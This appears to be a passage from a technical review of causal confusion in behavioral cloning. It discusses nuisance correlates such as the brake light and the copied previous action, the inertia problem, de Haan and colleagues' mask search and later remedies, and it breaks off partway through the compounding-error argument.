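# Causal confusion in imitation learning and the distribution shift a learner's own policy creates

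## Behavioral cloning and the failure to be explained

Causal confusion occurs when a machine learning to imitate an expert bases its predictions on features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. The learner trains on recordings of the expert and comes to predict the recorded actions almost perfectly, but does badly as soon as it acts for itself. Most of the early cases came from self-driving cars, such as the car that stops at a red light and never pulls away. The same pattern has since appeared in video games and robot arms. Researchers agree on what happens but dispute why, and this matters in practice because each explanation suggests a different fix.

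The *expert* is whoever already does the task well. It may be a human driver, or a program that can read the exact position of every car in a simulator. Each run by the expert leaves a *demonstration*, a recording that pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the expert's action at that moment. (The readings may contain less than the expert knew.) A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. *Behavioral cloning* is the plainest way to get one: treat the recordings as labeled examples and fit a policy to them by supervised learning. With N recorded observations oₜ and expert actions aₜ, cloning looks for the policy π that minimizes

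(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oₜ), aₜ)

where ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, for instance the squared difference between two steering angles. The idea is old. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it to 1964. Its attraction is that it needs no trial and error on a real road and no numerical definition of good driving, and that ordinary human drivers produce the data for it every day.

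A clone can be judged by its *held-out error*, which is its prediction error on expert demonstrations not used in training, or by its *deployed performance*, which is how well it does when its own actions determine what it sees next. For a program that labels photographs, held-out error predicts deployed performance fairly well, because a label has no effect on which photograph comes next. But a car that steers slightly too far left will next see the road from a position the expert may never have recorded. Researchers call the difference between the inputs under the expert's policy and those under the learner's own *policy-induced shift*, though they disagree about what kind of shift it is.

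### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about two neural networks of identical design, both trained to imitate the same driver. One receives a camera image that shows the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well and the other does not.

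The failure comes from a small dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who brakes usually keeps the pedal down for many frames, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits nearly all of the recording and fails only around the important moments when braking starts or ends. Once the network is driving, the light turns on only after the network brakes, but the network brakes only after the light turns on, so it never starts braking. De Haan and colleagues present this as a thought experiment. It illustrates what they regard as the telltale symptom, that the network with more information drives worse.

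In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from the pedestrian in the road to the driver's braking, and another from the braking to the light. No arrow runs from the light to the driver, but the light still predicts the driver's next action, because a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago, and so turned on the light, is usually still there. The pedestrian is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. The light is a *nuisance correlate*, an input that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations without influencing it.

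An *intervention*, written do(X), sets a variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Suppose a mechanic wires the brake light to a switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light without moving the driver's foot. In ordinary recordings, the driver is very likely to be braking when the light is on, but under do(light on), braking is exactly as likely as it would have been anyway. A policy that relies on the light works only while the light's usual causes stay in place. Those causes change when the clone drives, because its own braking then controls the light.

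### A hazard, a noisy sensor and a copied action

In a toy example, a hazard is either on or off, and at each time step it switches with probability 0.05, so in the long run it is on half the time. The expert sees the hazard and brakes exactly when it is on. The learner cannot see the hazard and relies on a sensor that is correct 90% of the time, with errors that are independent from one step to the next. The car's actions do not affect the hazard.

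A clone whose only input is the sensor can do no better than follow it. It errs on 10% of steps both on held-out recordings and on the road, because the sensor's reliability does not depend on who is driving.

Now give the learner a second input, the previous action. In the recordings this is the expert's previous action, and therefore a perfect record of whether the hazard was on one step earlier. The odds that the hazard has not switched since then are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19:1. The odds that the sensor is right are only 9:1. When the two inputs disagree, the evidence favors the previous action by 19 to 9, and when they agree there is nothing to decide. The best predictor therefore copies the previous action every time and makes no use of the sensor. On average, a thousand recorded steps break down like this:

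| | Previous action equals the expert's current action | Previous action differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor right | 855 | 45 |
| Sensor wrong | 95 | 5 |

Copying is wrong on the 50 steps in the right-hand column, while following the sensor is wrong on the 100 steps in the bottom row. The extra input has therefore cut held-out error from 10% to 5%.

On the road, the previous action is the clone's own rather than the expert's. The clone copied that action from the step before, so its first action repeats forever, and the car either brakes at every step or never brakes. Because the hazard is on half the time, deployed error gradually rises to 50%, which is chance level. If the first action is right, the chance that the clone is wrong k steps later is (1 − 0.9ᵏ)/2, which is 5% after one step, about 33% after ten and 44% after twenty. Researchers call this behavior *latching*, or the copycat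 or inertia problem.

The earlier state of the hazard is the confounder because it caused the expert's earlier action and, by persisting, usually causes the current one. In the recordings, if the expert braked one step earlier, the probability that the expert brakes now is 0.95. If an intervention forces the earlier braking, that probability drops to 0.5, because a forced action carries no information about the hazard.

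The learner found the most accurate predictor available on expert data, so it made no statistical error. The worse driver has the lower held-out error even when that error is measured correctly. This would change if the hazard switched with a probability above 0.10, because the sensor would then be the better guide and the best predictor would follow it.

### Copying on real and simulated roads

Engineers encountered the problem decades before anyone described it in causal terms. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, it could follow a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. One of its 1,217 inputs was its own previous output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. This relation seldom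 changes between two images, so the network could get the current output right almost every time by copying that input. Pomerleau anticipated this and gave the input random values early in training, until the network had learned to determine the relative brightness from the image. The problem has the same structure as the hazard example, and randomizing the input was effectively an intervention, though Pomerleau did not call it one.

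Pomerleau also pointed out that a network must see how to return to the road center after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately. This need became pressing when Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the synthetic pictures with about five minutes of watching a human drive. A competent human stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates a recovery. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and adjusted the steering label to match. The clone lacks examples of the situations its own errors produce, but no nuisance correlate is involved. Much of the later dispute concerns how this problem relates to the copying problem.

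The copying problem came up again in a project to teach a 50-centimeter off-road truck to avoid obstacles. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the team planned to show the network two consecutive camera frames so that it could pick up some motion, but dropped the plan because two frames reveal how fast the truck is turning. Steering is smooth over time, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the human driver's next steering angle, and a good approximation of the right answer was "hidden in the input". LeCun, Muller and colleagues wrote in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* that a robot trained this way "would simply turn in circles". This was an argument for using single frames, and neither document reports a run in which the truck circled. The project also showed that held-out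 error can understate driving performance as well as overstate it. The single-frame network put the steering in the wrong category (left, straight or right) on 35.8% of test frames and still avoided obstacles well, partly because a truck can often pass a tree on either side.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained clones in the CARLA driving simulator on between 2 and 100 hours of demonstrations from a programmed expert. Each clone received a camera image and the car's speed, which a policy needs to decide whether to accelerate or brake. But a car standing still in the recordings, say at a red light, almost always stays still in the next instant, so the clone learns to associate low speed with no acceleration. It then stops too much and has difficulty starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues named the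 inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure when the car stayed still, without apparently using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes grew with the amount of training data. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well raised success rates but did not eliminate the problem.

The eight-second rule detects only a symptom, since a car may stand still for other reasons. Chance in training also affects how a clone behaves. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with the same data and design but different random seeds. In dense traffic, one was much more likely to end an episode by hitting another vehicle, while the other often stopped even when there was no danger. The correlation in the data therefore makes it possible to learn the habit, but does not determine how strongly a particular clone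 will learn it.

The most informative results come from a study with a different purpose. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) tested whether an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians, computed from a dashboard camera, would help a clone drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They recorded 2.5 million frames of the game's own navigation system driving, and tested the clones in eight places absent from the training data. They also varied the sketch, adding the car's own recent path in some versions and a road map in others, and putting either the direction of travel or north at the top.

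| Top of sketch | Added to sketch | Held-out error | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Travel | own path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Travel | map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |
| North | nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North | own path | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North | map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 3.46 ± 4.02 |

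Wang and colleagues label the error column "perplexity", but it reports cross-entropy. This is the average negative log-probability that the clone assigns to the expert's action, so it can fall below 1. In an intervention, the game's AI took over because the car had got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds.

The clone that could see its own path predicted the expert better than any other version and drove worse than any other. In the direction-of-travel sketch, the distance between interventions fell by almost half and collisions nearly doubled. The collision figures vary too widely for one pair of rows to prove much, but the north-up rows show the same pattern. Adding the map also made driving worse but did not improve held-out error, so extra input alone does not make prediction improve while driving worsens. A shortage of recoveries in the data is not an obvious explanation either, because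 Wang and colleagues had pushed the expert off course with random noise every 30 seconds so that the recordings would contain corrections. Their explanation was that cloning overfits to the expert's data distribution. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the two direction-of-travel rows that did not include the map as strong evidence that clones misidentify causes.

These experiments are old and their networks are tiny by present standards, but the pattern persists. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four current types of robot policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm and ran 930 trials on the real robot. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest pose. The ranking by error is partly an artifact, because Cowling had to average the error over 24 future steps for this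 policy and as many as 100 for another, but the immobility is not. Cowling likens it to the inertia problem, and removing the idle period before the demonstrator's first movement from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and observed that each instance had so far needed either its own fix or the more demanding remedy of querying the expert online. They called this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

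Researchers have proposed four competing explanations. De Haan and colleagues argue that the clone has learned the wrong causes, because recordings alone do not show which inputs caused the expert's actions and which were only correlated with them. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the standard cases contain no true confounder, and that the learner's errors feed back into its later inputs and produce ordinary *covariate shift*, a change in how often inputs occur while the right output for each stays the same. A third explanation is that the expert had information the learner lacks. On this view, the expert's past actions are evidence about the hidden hazard, and the clone wrongly treats its own past actions as the same kind of evidence. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that copying the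 previous action is a shortcut, easier to learn than the task itself, and that training will favor it whenever the expert changes action less often than a good policy errs.

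## First view: the clone has learned the wrong causes

De Haan and colleagues attribute the clone's failure to what it learned before it drove. A clone that relied on the pedestrian rather than the brake light would keep driving well, even once its own braking controlled the light. On this view, the policy-induced shift only exposes an error the clone had already learned.

### The causal graph

At each moment the learner observes n variables, X₁ to Xₙ, and the expert takes an action A. De Haan and colleagues assume that some of these variables cause the action and the rest, the nuisance variables, do not. They combine the previous state and action into a single variable Z, and draw an arrow from Z to each of X₁ to Xₙ. No arrow runs directly from Z to A, so the past can affect the expert only through the current observation.

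Z is the confounder in this graph. In the brake-light story, it contains the pedestrian and the braking of a moment ago, which together make the light correlate with the current braking. (Spencer and colleagues object that nothing here is truly confounded.)

When the clone takes over, Z contains the clone's action instead of the expert's. This changes how the light relates to the correct action, but not how the expert would respond to a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy is fully robust to such shifts only if it relies solely on the true causes.

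This view treats any shift in the inputs as an intervention on them. The clone then has to match p(A | do(X)), the probability of each expert action when someone sets all n inputs from outside. Wiring the brake light to a switch was such an intervention on a single input.

In this graph, the learner's inputs include every cause of the expert's action, so the right choice of inputs captures them all. This differs from the hazard example, where the learner never sees the hazard itself.

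### What the proposition proves

De Haan and colleagues prove that a learner that matches p(A | do(X)) must have the right graph. Suppose the expert's graph and the learner's graph both have the form above, and the learner's model gives every action the same probability as the expert's under every setting of the inputs. Suppose also that the models are *faithful*, which means that two variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Then the two graphs are identical.

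Setting the inputs from outside removes every arrow into them, so an input can be related to the action only through its own arrow to the action. Assuming faithfulness, an input is then independent of the action exactly when it has no such arrow. Since the learner and the expert agree on all the probabilities, the same inputs are independent of the action in both models, so the same arrows are missing from both graphs.

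The argument depends mostly on the premise that the learner matches the expert under every setting of the inputs. A deployed clone encounters only the settings that its own driving produces. A policy could rely on a wrong input and still drive well if this caused errors only in situations that never arise. The right causal graph does not guarantee good driving either. ALVINN steered by the road, which is the true cause of a driver's steering, and still needed training on Pomerleau's shifted images.

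### Why recordings alone do not reveal the causes

Statisticians can sometimes infer parts of a causal graph from data recorded without intervening. One widely used method, the PC algorithm, tests which variables remain related once the values of others are known. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, an input should count as a cause of the action exactly when it carries information about the action that Z does not.

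They tried this test on MountainCar, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner saw the car's position, its velocity, and its previous action, which they had added as a nuisance variable. The table shows the *mutual information* between each input and the expert's action, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

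| Input | Bits about the expert's action | Bits once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First state variable (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state variable (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Simple correlation cannot identify the previous action as the nuisance variable, because the previous action carries more information about the expert's choice than one of the true causes does. The test in the right-hand column was meant to distinguish the nuisance variable from the true causes, but all three values fall almost to zero, and the largest belongs to the nuisance variable. Taken at face value, these results would mean that none of the inputs causes the expert's action.

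The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous position, velocity and action determine the current position and velocity, so the current values add no information once the previous ones are known. This violates faithfulness, because there is an arrow in the causal graph but no corresponding dependence appears in the data. De Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in most realistic tasks. For example, a car's window frame looks the same in every image, and a robot's goal often stays constant throughout a run.

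The proposition assumes faithfulness too, but determinism does not undermine its proof. The proof requires only that each cause affects the action when someone sets the inputs directly, and setting the car's position directly breaks its connection to the past. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires intervention.

### Clones that can see the previous action

To measure the damage, de Haan and colleagues built two versions of each of five tasks. In the confounded version, the clone could see the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the action appeared as an extra number in the observation, which the clean version replaced with random noise. For the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen, which the clean version left out. The clones in both versions had the same network design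 and learned from the same demonstrations.

All the clones reached almost zero held-out error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clean clones approached the expert's reward, while the confounded clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded clone had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward. Wang and colleagues had found the same reversal in driving. The benchmarks also isolate the cause, because the two versions differ by only one added input.

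Showing the previous action on the screen seems to make causal confusion possible but not certain. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action on the screen, and found confusion in only a few of them. Their agents learned from recorded rewards as well as recorded actions, so the count may not carry over to cloning.

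### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy separates learning how to act from choosing which inputs to use. A *mask* G is a list of n ones and zeros, one for each input, that keeps some inputs and hides the others. Each mask is a guess about which inputs are causes. There are 2ⁿ possible masks, so MountainCar, with three inputs, has eight.

Training a separate network for each mask soon becomes impractical, so they train one network to work with all of them. At each training step they draw a mask at random, hide the inputs it marks with a zero, and train the network to predict the expert's action from the rest. The network f minimizes

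E_G[ℓ(f(X ⊙ G, G), A)]

where ℓ is the usual penalty for disagreement and X ⊙ G is the observation with the hidden inputs set to zero. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can tell a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. After training, fixing the mask turns the network into a policy that uses only the chosen inputs.

The next stage leaves the network unchanged and searches for the best mask. If an expert is available to answer questions, the search works as follows:

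1. Run a mixture of the masked policies and record the states it reaches.
2. Pick out the states where the masked policies disagree most, measured by how far each policy's action probabilities lie from the mixture's on average.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Score masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers, and keep the best.

Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. A policy will brake if given only the pedestrian as input, but not if given only the light. The expert's answer, to brake, is evidence against every mask that keeps the light and hides the pedestrian, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out many masks.

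If no expert is available, the search picks a mask, runs the masked policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then repeats this, increasingly favoring masks similar to those that earned high rewards. This requires a numerical measure of success, which cloning was supposed to make unnecessary, though one total per episode is enough.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion masks, so neither search can try them all. Instead, each search fits a weight wᵢ for each input by linear regression on the masks it has tried. The next mask keeps input i with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)), where a larger τ makes the choice more random. Because each input is weighted separately, this scoring cannot represent two inputs that are useful only in combination.

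Hiding a single pixel of an image accomplishes little, so De Haan and colleagues first compressed each frame to 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. They used a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. Ideally, each number describes one feature that can vary on its own, such as the height of a paddle. Researchers call such a representation *disentangled*.

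### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues compared their method with three others. DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert to label the states it reached, and retrains on all the data. The dropout baseline trains with the same random masks but hides nothing afterwards. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy by running it and adjusting it until its behavior resembles the expert's demonstrations.

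| Method | MountainCar and Hopper | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search by running policies | Close to the clean clone after tens of episodes | Equal to the clean clone in Pong and UpNDown, improved in Enduro |
| Mask search by expert queries | Part of the gap closed with few queries | Ineffective |
| DAgger | Similar rewards after hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper | — |
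| Dropout | Better than the confounded clone, worse than mask search | Improved only in UpNDown |
| GAIL | Matched mask search on Hopper after about 1,500 episodes | No better than chance |

The Atari comparison uses a clean clone that also had to work from compressed frames, which cost it some reward.

These results are the best evidence for the first view, because the search changes only the choice of inputs and leaves the demonstrations and the network's weights the same. If the confounded clone had failed because it lacked practice in the states its own errors produced, hiding one input would not have supplied that practice. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search that ran policies also recovered exactly the true causes.

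To check the chosen mask in Pong, de Haan and colleagues gave random values to all the numbers it hid, which the search had classed as nuisances, and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable. With a random mask of equal size, the ball and paddles changed too.

Another comparison shows that nearly all the useful information came from the interventions rather than the recordings. In one version of the method, de Haan and colleagues first used the recordings to estimate which graphs were likely, and favored those during training. This helped early in the search on MountainCar but made little difference elsewhere.

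GAIL performed about equally well on the confounded and clean versions of Hopper, so including the previous action in its input did not clearly hurt it. GAIL learns from its own runs, where copying the previous action does not produce expert behavior. It avoids the confusion without identifying any causes, but it needs many more episodes.

The Atari failures revealed a weakness in the search by expert queries, which relies on agreement with the expert. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this agreement is an imperfect proxy for reward. In Pong, for example, a policy could differ from the expert while the ball is far away and lose nothing, or agree on almost every frame and still miss the ball.

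The method also depends on disentangled inputs, because no mask can hide the previous action and keep the position when every input contains some of both. To test this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, so that each new input was a blend of position, velocity and previous action. After 20 expert queries, the average reward was −140 with the ordinary inputs and −165 with the blended ones. The reward in MountainCar is −1 per time step, so the car took about 25 steps longer to get out of the valley with blended inputs. After 30 episodes of running policies instead of querying the expert, the average rewards were −137 and −145.

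The largest reservation is that the experimenters added the nuisance variables themselves. Because they supplied the previous action as a separate number or symbol, they guaranteed that a good mask existed. In real driving, one may not exist. In the inertia problem, for instance, keeping the car's speed as an input preserves the shortcut, but hiding it removes a true cause. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their solution only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

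### Choosing how each demonstration starts

De Haan and colleagues' search requires either an expert who answers questions or a measure of success. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither. It relies on experimenters being able to choose the state in which each demonstration begins, as they usually can.

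In the middle of a recording, almost all variables are correlated because they share a past. At the first step, only the hidden randomness that set up the scene can link the starting state to a nuisance feature. If the experimenter draws the starting state at random, this link disappears. Any remaining relation between the starting state and an observed feature must then come from the state affecting the feature.

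Pfrommer and colleagues test each feature at the first step and keep it if some state variable is statistically related to both the feature and one of the expert's actions over the next H steps. Otherwise they hide it. They test for a relation with Hoeffding's D, which can detect any form of dependence between two quantities, using one pair of values from each demonstration.

They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that:

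- the causal graph stays the same at every time step, so that a test at the first step applies to later ones
- the expert uses only features that reflect the underlying state
- the expert reacts to a feature within H steps
- the probability distributions are continuous enough for the statistical test to work.

They also prove that randomizing the start lets the test catch every nuisance feature it would have caught otherwise, and that in some systems it catches more. The guarantee is one-sided, because the procedure may still keep some nuisance features.

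The experiments used two simulated tasks, with a visual record of the previous action in the corner of each image. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a square changed from green to red depending on the last force applied. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves toward a target, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques. The procedure correctly hid the CartPole square, and its clone performed almost as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In Reacher, its clone also did much better than an ordinary clone but not as well as one trained with the dot covered by hand, probably because the autoencoder had not separated the features cleanly.

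The test was easier in these tasks than it would often be elsewhere. The first step has no previous action, so Pfrommer and colleagues gave the square and the dot random values there. The nuisance feature was therefore pure noise at the only step where the procedure examined it. A car's speed, by contrast, is part of its state and does influence the driver, so the procedure would correctly keep it, and the inertia problem would remain.

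### Training more often on the exceptions

Gupta and colleagues looked for the missing information in the recordings themselves. They worked in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns to maximize its reward using fixed recordings that include rewards. These recordings usually contain a few moments when the misleading correlation doesn't hold, such as when a light turns red with no stopped car ahead. Ordinary training samples all moments equally, so it rarely samples these exceptions.

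Nobody knows in advance which moments are the exceptions, so Gupta and colleagues trained several copies of the network that estimates how good each action is. They sampled a moment more often when the copies gave different estimates of how much better the action was than the alternatives. In another version, they favored moments where the network's estimate was most inconsistent with the recorded reward and what came next. Both are forms of *active sampling* and change how often the agent trains on each recorded moment, without requiring new data.

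The first test was a small grid world in which the agent follows other cars toward a traffic light. A yellow tile lights up whenever the car ahead has stopped, and obeying the tile gives the best action for 98% of the recorded data. With equal sampling, agents that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps as agents that could not. Active sampling removed most of this delay, but the version based on inconsistent estimates varied a lot between training runs.

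In a maze task, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in another 200. Active sampling matched the best performance of equal sampling in half the training steps, and both ended at about the same level. Lower-scoring agents could still navigate difficult mazes to the top right corner, so they were confused only about where the goal was. A test with the same mix of episodes as the training data would have hidden this confusion. Scores on that test would have leveled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, and an experimenter might have stopped training there.

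The gain in final performance was larger in the racing game Enduro with the previous action on the screen. Equal sampling scored 660, and the three versions of active sampling scored between 890 and 1,000. Active sampling with 70% of the data beat equal sampling with all of it, so making better use of the exceptions helped more than adding data of the same kind.

These results suggest that recordings can sometimes reveal the causes. De Haan and colleagues showed only that one family of statistical tests fails when states follow deterministically from the past. If the recordings include moments when the tile and the traffic light call for different actions, a policy that fits every moment has to use the traffic light. Equal sampling also reduced the confusion eventually, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that confusion may be mainly a product of how training proceeds. But equal sampling works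 only if the recordings contain such moments, because if two inputs always agree in the data, no way of sampling can show which one mattered.

### Masks for robot arms

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest recent successor to de Haan and colleagues' method. Chen's team started from the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that predicts a block of future actions at once, and trained it to control two simulated robot arms, one of which picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. During training, six other cubes lay on the table, always in the same places. The team removed them for the test.

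Chen and colleagues then added random masks over the image features during training and searched for the best mask by running the policy, as de Haan and colleagues had done. They call the result Causal-ACT. The table shows the share of attempts that ended in a successful transfer.

| Policy | Other cubes present | Other cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT with the mask from the search | 0.96 | 0.82 |
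| Causal-ACT with a random mask | — | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT with nothing hidden | — | 0.02 |
| ACT trained with one to six other cubes, evenly varied | — | 0.91 |

The search helped, since a random mask did much worse. The very low score with nothing hidden probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the network almost never saw a nearly complete image in training. Each image produces 153,600 features, and each random mask hides about half of them. Chen and colleagues also suspect this lack of training. The most successful policy used no mask and learned from demonstrations in which the other cubes varied, though this required more demonstrations and some idea of what would change.

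It is less clear that ACT failed through causal confusion. The six cubes never moved during training, so their positions could not have helped the policy predict the expert's next action. Their removal was also a change in the environment that the policy's actions did not cause. The experiment shows that a mask can make a policy less sensitive to irrelevant objects, but it provides little evidence about nuisance correlates that the policy's own actions disturb.

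Chen and colleagues also argue that the inputs need not be disentangled. They prove that the expert's action remains a well-defined function of its causes even when the inputs influence one another. But de Haan and colleagues had difficulty with the rotated MountainCar inputs because a single input could contain both a cause and a nuisance, and this proof does not show that a mask can separate them. The high score after the search suggests that the image features were separate enough for this task.

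Masks and searches of this kind have not become a standard solution. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) counts de Haan and colleagues' interventions among "heuristic or environment-specific" solutions. *What Matters, When?* (2026) focuses instead on diagnosing which visual cue misled a robot policy, which object it mistook as a result, and when the error began to affect behavior. The diagnosis then guides the choice of intervention.

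### Asking people what mattered

Another way to find the causes is to get more information from the demonstrator. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. They reasoned that people look at what matters to their decisions, so an eye tracker can collect this information without anyone having to question the demonstrator. They used the gaze data only during training, when they penalized the network if its internal activity was strong in parts of the image the person had ignored or weak in parts the person had looked at, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

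Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to nuisance variables if the person's gaze is unaffected by those variables and the network's internal representation contains exactly the information in the gaze. They point out that neither condition holds strictly, since people get distracted and a good policy needs more information than where someone looked. Even so, their method's improvement over ordinary cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari and 76% larger in CARLA.

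Gaze can separate a pedestrian from a brake light because they are in different parts of the image. It helps less when a cause and a nuisance share a location. A driver who watches the road sees both the traffic ahead and the car's own motion, and the gaze record does not show which one made the driver brake.

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a more explicit approach for robots, in which people place physical markers on the important objects and name them aloud. The robot uses the words to hide irrelevant parts of the image and the markers to learn the relevant positions. This approach needs fewer demonstrations than existing methods, but the person has to know what matters and mention it.

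Experts can also answer questions after the learner has acted, and the main burden is then the number of questions. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, ask the expert only about states that are far from any the expert has already labeled. On simulated robots, this reduced the number of queries by up to 96% and matched or exceeded the expert's reward. De Haan and colleagues instead targeted states where the masked policies disagree, which can be close to labeled ones. For example, a scene with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off may look almost identical to a recorded scene with the light on, so choosing queries by distance could miss the state that would expose the confusion.

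### When the designer already knows the cause

Some recent methods skip the search because their designers already know which input should matter. *CofactVLA* (2026) deals with robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction but tend to act on the images alone. It computes the policy's response with and without the instruction, then uses the difference to strengthen the instruction's influence. This intervention on the policy's inputs can show what the policy relies on, but the knowledge of what the expert relied on comes from the designers, who decide that the instruction should matter.

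Guo and colleagues provide a simpler example from November 2026. They leave a large robot policy unchanged and train a small network to correct its actions. Whenever a human operator takes over, the small network learns from the difference between the operator's action and the action the large policy would have taken. Guo and colleagues prove that giving the small network the large policy's action as an input turns the task into cloning the operator from scratch. The small network can cancel that action exactly, and must then predict the operator's whole action, which is too much to learn from a handful of takeovers.

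The test was a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The large policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on its own. Adding a correction network that could not see the intended action raised success to 95%, while adding one that could see it lowered success to 40%.

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, but they prove only that the extra input makes the correction as hard to learn as the whole task, not that the network mistakes the intended action for a cause. Their remedy still follows the first view's reasoning. The operator acted because of the scene, and the robot never carried out the intended action, so they removed that input before training.

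## Second view: the learner's errors feed back into its inputs

Spencer and colleagues argue that the brake light and the copied action are versions of the problem Pomerleau's shifted images were meant to solve. Every clone makes some errors, each error changes what the clone sees next, and the unfamiliar input makes another error more likely. This feedback is especially fast when an input reveals the clone's previous action, because an error then shows up in the next input.

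On this view, using the previous action is not inherently wrong, and a policy often needs it to act smoothly, as Spencer and colleagues point out. But the previous action predicts the right next action much better in the recordings than when the policy itself is driving. Spencer and colleagues therefore propose measuring this shift and correcting for it, instead of searching for nuisance variables to hide from the policy.

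### How small errors add up

The mathematics behind this view is older than the dispute. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a clone's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Then

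J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost when the clone acts and J(π*) the expected total cost when the expert acts.

Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has seen only states that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate in the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, the clone may reach states the expert never visits, where a low ε does not limit its error rate. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T). The error rates average ε, so their sum is Tε and the bound is T²ε.

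For example, with an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the clone has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path. Leaving it can add up to 100 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost can reach 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected extra cost would be 0.1.

Some tasks really do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor sees the correct previous output during training but its own previous output afterwards. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

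T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2

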